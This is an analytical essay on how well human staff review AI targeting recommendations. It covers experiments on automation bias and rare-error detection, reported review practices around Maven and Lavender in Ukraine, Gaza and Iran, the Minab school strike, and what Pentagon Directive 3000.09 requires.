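Dividing a staff's hours by the number of recommendations it must review gives the average time for each one, but not how many mistakes reviewers will catch. Experiments give some idea of how many they catch, though mostly in simpler tasks than targeting. Many of these experiments study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to flag. If software labels a fuel truck as a launcher and an analyst accepts the label, the analyst has made an error of commission. Overlooking a real launcher because the software didn't flag it is an error of omission. People can also reject advice that is more reliable than their own judgment, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

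### Missiles, drones and busy operators

Cummings and Guerlain tested how much one person can handle when controlling the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight. They also worked out which parts of the operator's job to automate. In their experiment, 42 US Navy personnel controlled 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and had to redirect some to urgent new targets. One screen showed the missiles and targets on a map, and the other showed a table of the missiles that could still change course, next to a chat window.

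The operators did significantly worse on three measures of performance when they had 16 missiles. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) cites the study as evidence that one person can control up to 12, as long as the missiles fly themselves. Sixteen is only a third more than 12, so a headquarters that tests its staff at ordinary volumes could be close to the limit without knowing it.

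The participants were military operators doing a realistic job, which is rare in this field. But they only chose which missile to send and were not asked whether the target was valid or the software was wrong, so the study provides evidence about volume but doesn't measure automation bias.

*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes an unexpected problem with the chat window. Instructors had repeatedly told the operators that redirecting missiles came first and chat came last, but many still answered every message before dealing with an urgent missile. Those who were still typing ten seconds after an alert had lower overall scores for speed and accuracy. The correlation was moderate (−0.29), and Cummings calls the analysis exploratory because it wasn't part of the original design. Targeting cells also get a lot of messages, so if a cell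 loses staff and the number of messages stays the same, each reviewer will be interrupted more often.

In other experiments, software proposed the decisions. In one by Dunlap and colleagues, which Cummings, Bruni and colleagues summarize, a person supervised four, six or eight armed drones. The software suggested targets and routes, and the operator could accept a plan, reject it or submit a different one. Operators got into the habit of "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals". At higher levels of automation, the drones then hit more objects that weren't targets. The corps officer's "Accept. Accept. Accept." may describe the same habit.

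Studies have found mixed results when software acts unless the operator vetoes it, instead of waiting for approval. Ruff and colleagues found that people supervising up to four drones performed better and understood the situation better when the software had to wait for approval. Other work in the same review found that a veto system can improve performance, at least for scheduling and carrying out tasks. Both findings are plausible, because a veto system saves time when the software is right, but having to approve each action gives the operator a reason to check for errors.

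During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defense system had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decisions. They did not do so in time, and the system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The lack of time was probably not the only cause. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, the displays were confusing and often incorrect, and the crews admitted that they lacked training. Another 15 seconds with the same displays might not have helped them much.

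### Aircraft identified in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested reliance on AI advice among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had ten or seven seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then saw advice labeled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong.

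People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introduction to Maven could make new reviewers trust it more than they should.

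The differences are fairly small, though, and few people can have been at the top of the scale, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer also isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who misidentified the aircraft and then followed correct advice used the system well.

Participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. These rounds hid more of the aircraft and allowed less time, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time. The limit of seven or ten seconds also applied to the first identification, whereas people in a targeting cell are under time pressure when they check what the machine has already proposed.

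In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves. The paper's statistical model predicts that when the advice was wrong, cadets would switch to the wrong answer 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

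Even these rates probably understate how often people abandoned a correct answer after the AI contradicted it, because some of the wrong advice went to people whose first answer was already wrong in the same way. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent. If their first answers in the test were about as accurate, and half of the advice was wrong, then when the AI contradicted a correct answer, cadets switched roughly 10 percent of the time and civilians roughly 35 percent.

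The civilians had little reason to refuse advice, since they got only 52 percent right on a choice between two options, which is barely better than guessing. But the gap between cadets and civilians remains after the model adjusts for practice scores. The model also adjusts for background in AI, which made no significant difference, so it seems unlikely that the cadets did better simply because they knew more about AI. Their military training may have helped, or the academy may select people who are less easily swayed.

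Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups refused correct advice in 44 to 45 percent of the rounds counted, much more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure is doubtful, though if correct it would make algorithm aversion the bigger problem. The paper describes counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, yet its total of 516 rounds for the cadets nearly equals the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 = 519). It therefore seems to count as refusals the rounds in which a cadet was right, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the same answer.

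Algorithm aversion can kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested as when it described the adviser as still in testing. The description made little difference to the civilians. The paper interprets the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in a real headquarters it would be sensible to trust a tested system more. In the experiment, however, the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so cadets who relied on the description were misled. The same could happen to an officer who hears that a model passed its tests, if those tests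 took place in a different desert from the one where it is being used.

The experiment differs from targeting in other ways. The cadets had volunteered for a small amount of course credit, they worked alone, and nobody would die if they were wrong. More importantly, the advice they received was wrong half the time, unlike advice from a system that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If that is right, officers who have watched Maven correctly identify hundreds of launchers might do worse than these cadets.

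An aircraft identification is also easier to check than text from a language model. Horowitz and Kahn point out that a language model may cite an article that doesn't exist and attribute it to a real author. Even a suspicious reviewer has to look up the article to find out that it was made up, which takes time. The programming forum Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT because so many contained subtle errors.

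The clearest test of time pressure is *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which examined how AI advice affects decisions in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. The advice improved people's performance overall, which is a reason not to treat every use of AI as a loss of scrutiny. Time pressure did not make participants fall for wrong advice more often, though according to the paper this may be because of how it simulated time pressure. But time pressure did make the consequences of wrong advice worse, as performance dropped by more than the lack of time alone would explain.

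This distinction between frequency and severity could matter for targeting. An image label is either right or wrong, so the most important measure is how often people accept a wrong one. An estimate of civilian casualties, however, can be off by two people or by 200. If hurried staff accept bad estimates no more often than before but make smaller corrections to the ones they change, a count of accepted errors wouldn't reveal the problem.

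### When errors are rare

As a machine makes fewer mistakes, each one becomes harder for a reviewer to catch, if reviewing works like other kinds of visual search. People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarizes it, people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

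Professionals show the same effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies of radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), well under 1 percent of cancer screenings and baggage checks turn up something dangerous. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners, though these rates are not typical.

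Eye-tracking experiments help explain why this happens. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also become less willing to call something a target, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more real targets.

For a reviewer of machine recommendations, the "target" is a wrong recommendation. The first part of the explanation applies only partly to confirming labels, because the yellow box already shows the analyst where to look. It applies much better to validation, where the reviewer has to search a file for the one report that a building is now a school. The second part applies to both tasks. A reviewer who has accepted 200 correct labels in a row will probably need stronger evidence to reject the next one.

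This is partly a reasonable response to the odds. Suppose some oddity, such as an unusual shadow, appears in 60 percent of wrong recommendations and 5 percent of correct ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, an odd-looking one has a 92 percent chance of being wrong. If 5 percent are wrong, the chance is 39 percent, and if 1 percent are wrong, it is 11 percent. At the 1 percent rate, a reviewer who rejected every odd-looking recommendation would reject about eight good ones for each bad one. Over time, the reviewer learns that such doubts are usually unfounded.

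Whether reviewers should ignore the alarms depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Letting eight launchers escape for an hour may be better than striking one family, especially if the staff can check again later. But the reviewer sees the eight false alarms and may never learn about the family.

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, is a separate problem, and it tends to decline during a long watch. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the classic vigilance experiments used signals that appeared only briefly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A satellite photograph also stays on the screen, so a tired analyst can look again. Live drone video is closer to the classic experiments, because a child who crosses a courtyard may be visible for only four seconds.

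The aircraft survey took the cadets a median of 12 minutes, so it can't show how they would perform in the eleventh hour of a shift. Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose track of a situation when they have too much to do, but also when they have too little, because they get bored and complacent. A spare reviewer who has been idle for two hours may therefore not review well when 30 recommendations arrive together.

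### Remedies that worked and remedies that failed

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to help people find rare targets, and only one increased detection. Forcing slower responses, the obvious remedy for hurried review, didn't help. Neither did having two people search together or adding common targets to the search alongside the rare ones. In the change that worked, they inserted short bursts in which targets were common and told people whether their answers were right. People found more of the rare targets afterwards, but they also raised more false alarms.

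These people had been free to look for longer and had chosen to stop, and making them wait before they answered did not make them look at anything new. Time still matters for checks that can't be done quickly. An officer who needs to call another office to validate a target cannot do so in 20 seconds. A rule that every review must last at least a minute would allow more time for such checks, but a bored officer could just wait for the minute to end.

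Short practice sessions with feedback would be easy to arrange before a shift. An instructor could show each reviewer 50 recommendations, half of them wrong, and then give the answers. Feedback would be harder to provide during a war, because the first damage report shows whether a missile hit the building, but staff may never find out whether the right person was inside.

Planting known errors in the real queue is another way to keep reviewers alert, and it would also measure how many errors they catch. The results from medicine aren't very encouraging, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such test cases did no better than having two people screen each image. A headquarters might still plant errors to measure how many reviewers catch, provided the software reliably removes them before anyone fires.

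Motivation can help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, though how common a target was mattered more. A headquarters that praises officers for decisions per hour rewards quick acceptance. It could instead credit them for each bad recommendation they catch. False feedback also reduces the tendency to miss rare targets, according to the title of *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, but commanders could hardly mislead their reviewers for long without losing their trust.

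A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that both simplistic and very demanding explanations from the software can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. According to the review, the best designs encourage people to engage critically with the output and check it independently. A display could help an analyst do this by putting yesterday's image next to today's, instead of showing only "launcher, 94 percent," which gives the analyst a reason to agree.

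One way to build in such a check is to have analysts form their own judgment before they see the machine's answer. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, so the experiments can't show how much it helped. Doing it for every image would remove much of the software's benefit, because analysts would again have to search without any boxes. A cell could do it for one image in 20, which would take relatively little time and would also reveal objects the software had missed, a kind of error the aircraft experiments didn't test.

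Training may help, as the cadets' results suggest, but it doesn't make people immune to automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from aviation that a system's design contributes to the bias even in highly trained pilots. The differences between people could be more useful to a smaller staff. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* finds that some of the variation in how well people find rare targets is predictable. A headquarters that keeps 20 of its 100 reviewers could keep the 20 who are best at catching errors, but only if it tested them before deciding whom to move.

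### How many errors get through

Suppose a targeting cell receives 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of the errors lets 15 through, while one who catches 40 percent lets 30 through. Both catch rates are hypothetical, since none of the experiments measured the rate in a working targeting cell.

If the number of recommendations doubles and the software is no more accurate, there are 100 errors, and the better reviewer lets 30 through. The reviewer's skill and the error rate among accepted targets haven't changed, but twice as many wrong targets go forward. To keep the number at 15, the reviewer would have to catch 85 percent of the errors. If the extra volume rushes the reviewer and the catch rate falls from 70 to 40 percent, 60 errors get through, four times as many as at the start.

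| Recommendations | Wrong | Get through if the reviewer catches 70% | Get through if the reviewer catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 15 | 30 |
| 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 30 | 60 |
| 2,000 | 50 (2.5%) | 15 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 3 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 30 | 60 |

More accurate software can reduce the number of errors that get through, even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If 1 percent of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who catches none of the errors lets ten through, fewer than the 15 that the careful reviewer missed at the start. The results of Wolfe and colleagues show the same pattern. In 1,000 images, missing 7 percent of 500 targets means 35 misses, while missing 30 percent of ten targets means three. The low-prevalence effect makes reviewers less useful, but it isn't by itself a reason to prefer a less accurate machine.

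That benefit disappears if commanders use the better software to handle many more targets. If the software makes 10,000 recommendations instead of 1,000 and 1 percent are wrong, there are 100 errors, and a reviewer who has become less alert because errors are rare might miss 60 of them.

The table leaves out the correct recommendations that a reviewer rejects. Anyone could catch all 50 errors by rejecting everything. If the careful reviewer also rejects 5 percent of the 950 correct recommendations, the cell loses about 48 good targets, and a commander who is short of targets will press for a more lenient reviewer. A fair test of review would count both the errors a reviewer accepts and the correct recommendations a reviewer rejects.

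Adding a second reviewer is the traditional way to catch more errors. If two people each catch 70 percent and their misses are unrelated, only 4.5 of the original 50 errors get through on average. But a cell with a fixed staff has to halve the time for each review to add a second one. If that lowers each person's catch rate to 45 percent, the two together catch about 70 percent, no better than one person with twice the time. At 50 percent each, they catch 75 percent. Their misses would be related, though, because a former barracks that now houses families looks like a barracks to both of them, so each would have to catch more than 45 percent for the pair to do better than one person with twice the time.

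## Reports of review in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran provide much less evidence about human review than experiments do. Armed forces publish how many targets they strike, but not how many their reviewers reject or how long each review takes. Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous interviews and, for one strike in Iran, from leaks about an investigation that the Pentagon has not released.

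### Ukraine: American detections and Ukrainian decisions

After Russia's invasion in 2022, the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to look for Russian forces and told Ukraine what it found. The Americans called these finds "points of interest," and Ukrainians decided which ones to strike. The published daily totals, 70 on some days and 267 on the record day, come from Katrina Manson's book and are presumably based on her interviews rather than military records.

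The record day averaged about 11 points an hour. One person checking them without a break would have had 5.4 minutes for each, and 20 people on duty around the clock would have had an hour and 48 minutes. The number of checkers isn't public, but a fairly small staff could have checked each point properly at this volume.

It is reasonable to infer that two organizations reviewed each target. The Americans confirmed that a mark on an image was probably a gun or a launcher, and the Ukrainians could compare it with their own drone video and their knowledge of the area before they fired. This is a better check than having a second analyst look at the same image, because the Ukrainians had their own sources.

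But each side could also have relied on the other. An American analyst might forward a doubtful launcher because the Ukrainians would check it again, while a Ukrainian officer might accept it because the Americans had satellites. The share of points that the Ukrainians rejected after checking would help show whether this happened, but no published account gives it. The number of points they struck would be a poor substitute, because they also left targets alone when short of ammunition.

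Targets in Ukraine were also fairly easy to review. A gun in a field near the front is hard to mistake for a home, and a mistaken strike there often wastes only a shell. The accounts from Gaza and Iran concern people and buildings, whose military role is much harder to judge from an image.

### Gaza: 20 seconds for each person

The best-known review time reported from these wars comes from "Lavender", an April 2024 article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham about a system called Lavender, which scored Gaza residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it had flagged as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One officer reported usually spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man.

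This check could catch women listed in error, because the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks, but it couldn't catch a man whom the system had flagged by mistake. The officers said the system had been wrong about 10 percent of the time in an earlier sample. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and nearly all of the men among them would have passed the check.

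The workload doesn't seem to explain why the check was so short. The officer described handling dozens of people a day, and checking 60 people at 20 seconds each takes only 20 minutes. At that pace, a team of 20 could have checked the entire list in just over ten hours each. The officers said the army didn't require them to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. If that is right, the check was short because the procedure required so little, and a larger staff following the same procedure would have been no more careful.

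The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The directives could have required this even if the officer's account of what happened is accurate. But the two accounts conflict over what Lavender was, because a database that only collects records would not give people scores.

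The 20-second figure is one anonymous officer's estimate of usual practice, and no log of review times has become public. The Guardian also published the officers' accounts, but from the same interviews, so its report is not independent confirmation. The accounts are somewhat more credible because the officers had taken part in the work and what they said reflected badly on them.

Later reporting supports their description of the setting more than it supports the number. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. In August 2025 +972, Local Call and The Guardian reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, at a time when Gaza's health ministry counted around 53,000 deaths in all. These findings bear on how much civilian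 harm the military accepted, but they don't show how long an officer looked at a name or what share of the deaths came from strikes on people Lavender had flagged.

### Iran: more than 1,000 targets in a day

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The reported total reached 5,500 by 11 March and 13,000 after 38 days, so the pace fell quickly after the first day.

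| Period | Targets struck | Average per day | One target every |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| Next 11 days, to 11 March | 4,500 | 410 | 3.5 minutes |
| Next 26 days | 7,500 | 290 | 5 minutes |

The totals come from the side that did the bombing. 72news.ru (2026), summarizing an article in The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had described the war mainly with numbers like these and that its leaders stopped holding press conferences after early May.

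The figure of one strike every 86 seconds measures how fast the missiles and bombs arrived, not how long anyone spent reviewing a target. If 42 people each spend an hour on a target, together they finish one about every 86 seconds. Many of the first day's targets had also been in American files for years. The number of reviewers who worked on the list isn't public.

In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, including assessing how each target fitted the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's review of the first day's worst mistake. They spoke to Bloomberg, whose investigation the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Nobody could have read a thousand entries in even ten minutes, so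 any careful reading must have come before or after this step.

The size of the increase to 1,000 targets depends on the baseline. CSIS reports a tenfold increase, which implies a baseline of about 100 targets. Others put the first day at nearly double the opening of the 2003 war, which implies a baseline of more than 500, so the two comparisons can't be counting the same thing. CSIS doesn't define its figure or give a source for it. The figure may be the number of targets one headquarters could develop and assign in a day, which is a measure of staff work. The comparison with 2003 may refer to targets struck or to the scale of the bombing, which depends mostly on how many aircraft and missiles are in range.

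Target counts are also hard to compare because one air base can count as a single target or as 30 aim points. The 2003 list of 25,240 aim points comes to about 840 a day. If the figure for Iran also counts aim points, the first day was only slightly above that average. None of these comparisons can show how much of the increase came from software rather than from having more missiles ready to fire.

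Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has given an assurance that humans make the final decisions about what to strike. According to Defense One, he also said that AI helps his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. Both statements can be accurate, because his assurance would hold whether a person read the whole file on a target or only glanced at its title before deciding. Nothing made public about the strike on a school in Minab suggests that software authorized it, so a human may well have made the final decision there too.

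### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Between 170 and 264 pupils were inside, according to Just Security, an online law journal.

Iranian authorities gave The New York Times the widely reported toll of 175. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets, which supports the reports of many deaths but doesn't confirm the total. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in early April the prosecutor in Minab gave a lower final toll of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Bloomberg counts at least 123 children. The prosecutor's total is probably more reliable because it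 came later and includes a breakdown of the dead, though it too comes from a government at war with the United States.

The school building had once belonged to the neighboring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence was built between them between 2013 and 2016. Workers removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink. Bloomberg's analysis of commercial images dates the completion of the separating walls and entrances to about 2017. An image from 2018 shows the sports field, play markings and bright walls.

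In 2019 a U.S. analyst examining possible future targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and wrote a remark about them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database from which the military develops targets. Staff reviewed the same building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the building's entry in that database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), another Bloomberg investigation.

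When the war began, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps to develop targets, sent Central Command data that still labelled the building as military. Officers at the command used the data to create the strike coordinates. This is the best-supported part of the story. The New York Times reported it on 11 March, The Washington Post (2026) confirmed the use of outdated data with a US official and a person familiar with the targeting, and Hürriyet Daily News carried a similar account from a person who knew the preliminary finding. The Post's Israeli sources said the Americans had not cross-checked this target with the Israeli military, which was also bombing Iran.

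The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, drawing on the American reports, says that targeting staff used satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. But the pitch and the painted walls were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. The imagery may have been a little older than reported, or too coarse to show them. If the school was visible and someone looked at the image without recognizing it, the military had the information and the failure was in review.

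The Pentagon has not published its own conclusions. According to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial inquiry had found US forces likely responsible. Cooper then ordered a fuller investigation under an Air Force general from outside his command. The general submitted it in April, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. In October, officials said they intended to withhold it until at least after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing. A House committee's bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completion, but this would have little effect while the Pentagon says the work isn't complete.

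On 22 November, 72news.ru reported that there was still no official explanation of the strike's cause. Nearly everything known about the investigation therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Several were directly involved in it, so they were well placed to know its findings, but they also chose what to disclose.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reached harsher conclusions in September. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found the United States had directed the strikes at the school building while aware of a substantial risk that it was a civilian object. The mission called this reckless and found reasonable grounds to consider it a war crime. It reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports center in Lamerd, which killed or injured 22 civilians. Central Command had said in March that its forces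 did not strike Lamerd that day.

The mission also gives a different reason for the attack. It says the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it properly. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the building got onto the target list because of its old label. The two accounts could both be true, since a report of a commander in a building is more believable if the database lists the building as belonging to the Revolutionary Guard. But if staff acted on a recent report, somebody was considering this building shortly before the strike and had a specific reason to look at it again. The 2003 strikes on Iraqi leaders failed in a similar way.

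### What is known about the role of AI

The published accounts trace the false label to the Defense Intelligence Agency's data, not to a computer vision model or a language model. The label predates the military's use of AI for this work. People fed the site and its label into Maven along with other potential targets, and the site "ultimately emerged", in Bloomberg's words, as a recommended target for the first day. That wording doesn't make clear whether the software ranked the site highly or people chose it from a list the software had organized.

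The officials did say that some staff at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some expected it to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence behind a target. Bloomberg could not establish why. Their reliance looks like automation bias, with staff taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. Palantir's defense may be correct under the contract, but it doesn't contradict the officials, because software can work as specified while its users believe it does more.

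Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags facts that might disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already caught some anomalies. This is an argument for using more software in review. For every target on the list, a program could compare the date of every entry with the date of the latest construction nearby, which would be tedious for a person. If the 2019 remark had been in a connected system, a fairly simple program could have found it.

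A program that checks for stale data can only compare the records it receives. Before the strike, staff wrongly assumed that Maven did this check. Now that the assumption is partly right, they have a better reason to skip their own check, and the cases that the program misses are more dangerous.

### Would a slower process have caught the mistake?

Defense One argued in March that Maven lets the targeting process move faster than people can validate its steps. Its main evidence was that Central Command apparently didn't check the agency's data against current imagery. That conclusion was the writer's inference rather than a finding of the investigation. The evidence fits other explanations equally well, since staff may also skip a check because they trust the database or because nobody has assigned it to them.

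Bloomberg's later reporting gives the argument more support. The officials said that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for finalizing targets and created a sense of urgency. They listed this as one of several causes, along with gaps in the information about the site, cuts in civilian-protection staff and overreliance on AI. They did not say how much each contributed, and Bloomberg's account doesn't show that anyone wanted to check the school and ran out of time.

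The rival explanation is that staff would have missed the error in a slower process too. The strongest evidence for this is that staff reviewed the building several times between 2019 and the war, with no assault to prepare for, and the entry stayed wrong. The reviewers may not have been asking whether the building was still military. Still, if more time were enough to correct such an entry, someone should have corrected it in nearly seven years.

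One precedent long predates Maven and involved no AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then the director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases used to check targets did not contain the embassy's correct location, although it had moved there about three years earlier. An intelligence officer had raised doubts about the target with colleagues, but the strike went ahead. The 2019 remark about Minab similarly had no effect.

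On present evidence, the school was on the list because of an old database entry, and the hurried planning may help explain why nobody removed it. Extra days would probably have changed little if the staff had spent them consulting the same database, but they would have helped if someone had looked at a recent picture, which showed the playground. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether a civilian-harm team, whose reviews normally include mapping the civilian surroundings, would have raised questions about the site.

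The investigation could help to decide between the explanations by showing how many proposed targets reviewers removed from the first day's list because the site had changed. If they removed 30 other former bases, the process was able to catch outdated entries and reviewers missed Minab, perhaps for lack of time. If they removed none from a list of more than a thousand, it is more likely that nobody was looking for such changes, and a slower schedule alone would not have helped.

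### Where more reviewers would have helped

If speed was the main problem, the military needs more reviewers in the last days before a strike, or fewer targets. Spending ten minutes checking a recent image of each of 1,000 targets would take 167 person-hours, or a little over eight hours for 20 people. Doing the same for all 13,000 targets over 38 days would take about 57 person-hours a day, or five people on 12-hour shifts. Even a headquarters in a hurry could probably manage this, as long as it had recent images of the sites and assigned someone to look at them.

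Some targets would take more than ten minutes to check. The school was unusually easy because its purpose was visible from above, but checking a former barracks that now houses families could take days.

If the old entry was the main problem, reviewers are needed years before any war, and a headquarters that counts only the staff of its wartime targeting cell would not notice that they were missing. If the target files for one country contained 10,000 entries and each needed an hour's check every year, the work would occupy about six people full-time. They would also need the authority to change the official entry, because the analyst in 2019 noticed the changes but the remark stayed in the wrong system.

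The UN mission's account would call for a different kind of reviewer. If commanders knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and struck it anyway, more analysts would only have told them what they already knew. A useful reviewer in that case would be someone who could stop the strike until the building's status was settled, such as a lawyer whose objection the commander couldn't easily override.

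## What the rules require and who is left to carry out review

A US officer who approves a strike with Maven's help works under Pentagon policy and the law of armed conflict, which both call for human judgment about targets. But neither the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons nor the main treaty rule on checking targets sets a minimum time for review, a minimum number of reviewers or a maximum number of targets per hour.

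### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

This is mainly a rule about design. A screen with accept and reject buttons allows judgment, even if the officer using it presses "accept" every few seconds. The military services must also certify that operators are trained to exercise this judgment, and anyone who authorizes the use of a weapon must do so with appropriate care. Training could improve officers' decisions, but it doesn't give them more time to decide.

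The directive's glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "operating state", but deliberately leaves "appropriate levels" vague. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, the US government argued that no single level of human judgment suits every situation. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while staff may have weeks to study a headquarters building, so a fixed minimum suited to the building could keep the crew from stopping the missile in time. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023), which annotated the directive, notes that the Pentagon left this wording unchanged in 2023 and that the phrase has been central to the American position in UN talks on autonomous weapons.

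Allied wording is no more precise. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, quotes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and the NATO standard as "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility.

### Whether the directive covers Maven

The directive counts a weapon system as semi-autonomous if the system identifies potential targets, cues them to an operator or ranks the selected ones, as long as the operator decides which to attack. That description nearly fits Maven. But the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which may include Maven because it is software that many people use to look at a map.

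The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons and the related equipment they need to be self-sufficient. A lawyer could argue that this includes software that sends coordinates straight to a launcher. The more natural reading is that Maven falls outside the directive, because the launcher can also fire on coordinates that arrive by radio.

That reading could become harder to defend as Maven takes on more functions. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defense official said Maven could in theory become a platform for commanding forces, which the official distinguished from a system that generates targets for people to review.

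Applying the directive to Maven would change how it is tested but would not give reviewers more time. As a semi-autonomous system, Maven would be exempt from the senior approval required for most autonomous weapons. It would still need realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, and the service that owns it would have to watch for changes in its operating environment that require new tests. That would be useful, because soldiers saw Maven's algorithms get worse when the weather changed.

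A weapon's category under the directive also depends on how people use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. If a weapon is classed as semi-autonomous because an operator selects its targets, it formally keeps that classification even when the operator selects whatever the software proposes.

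### The rewrite and the new targeting doctrine

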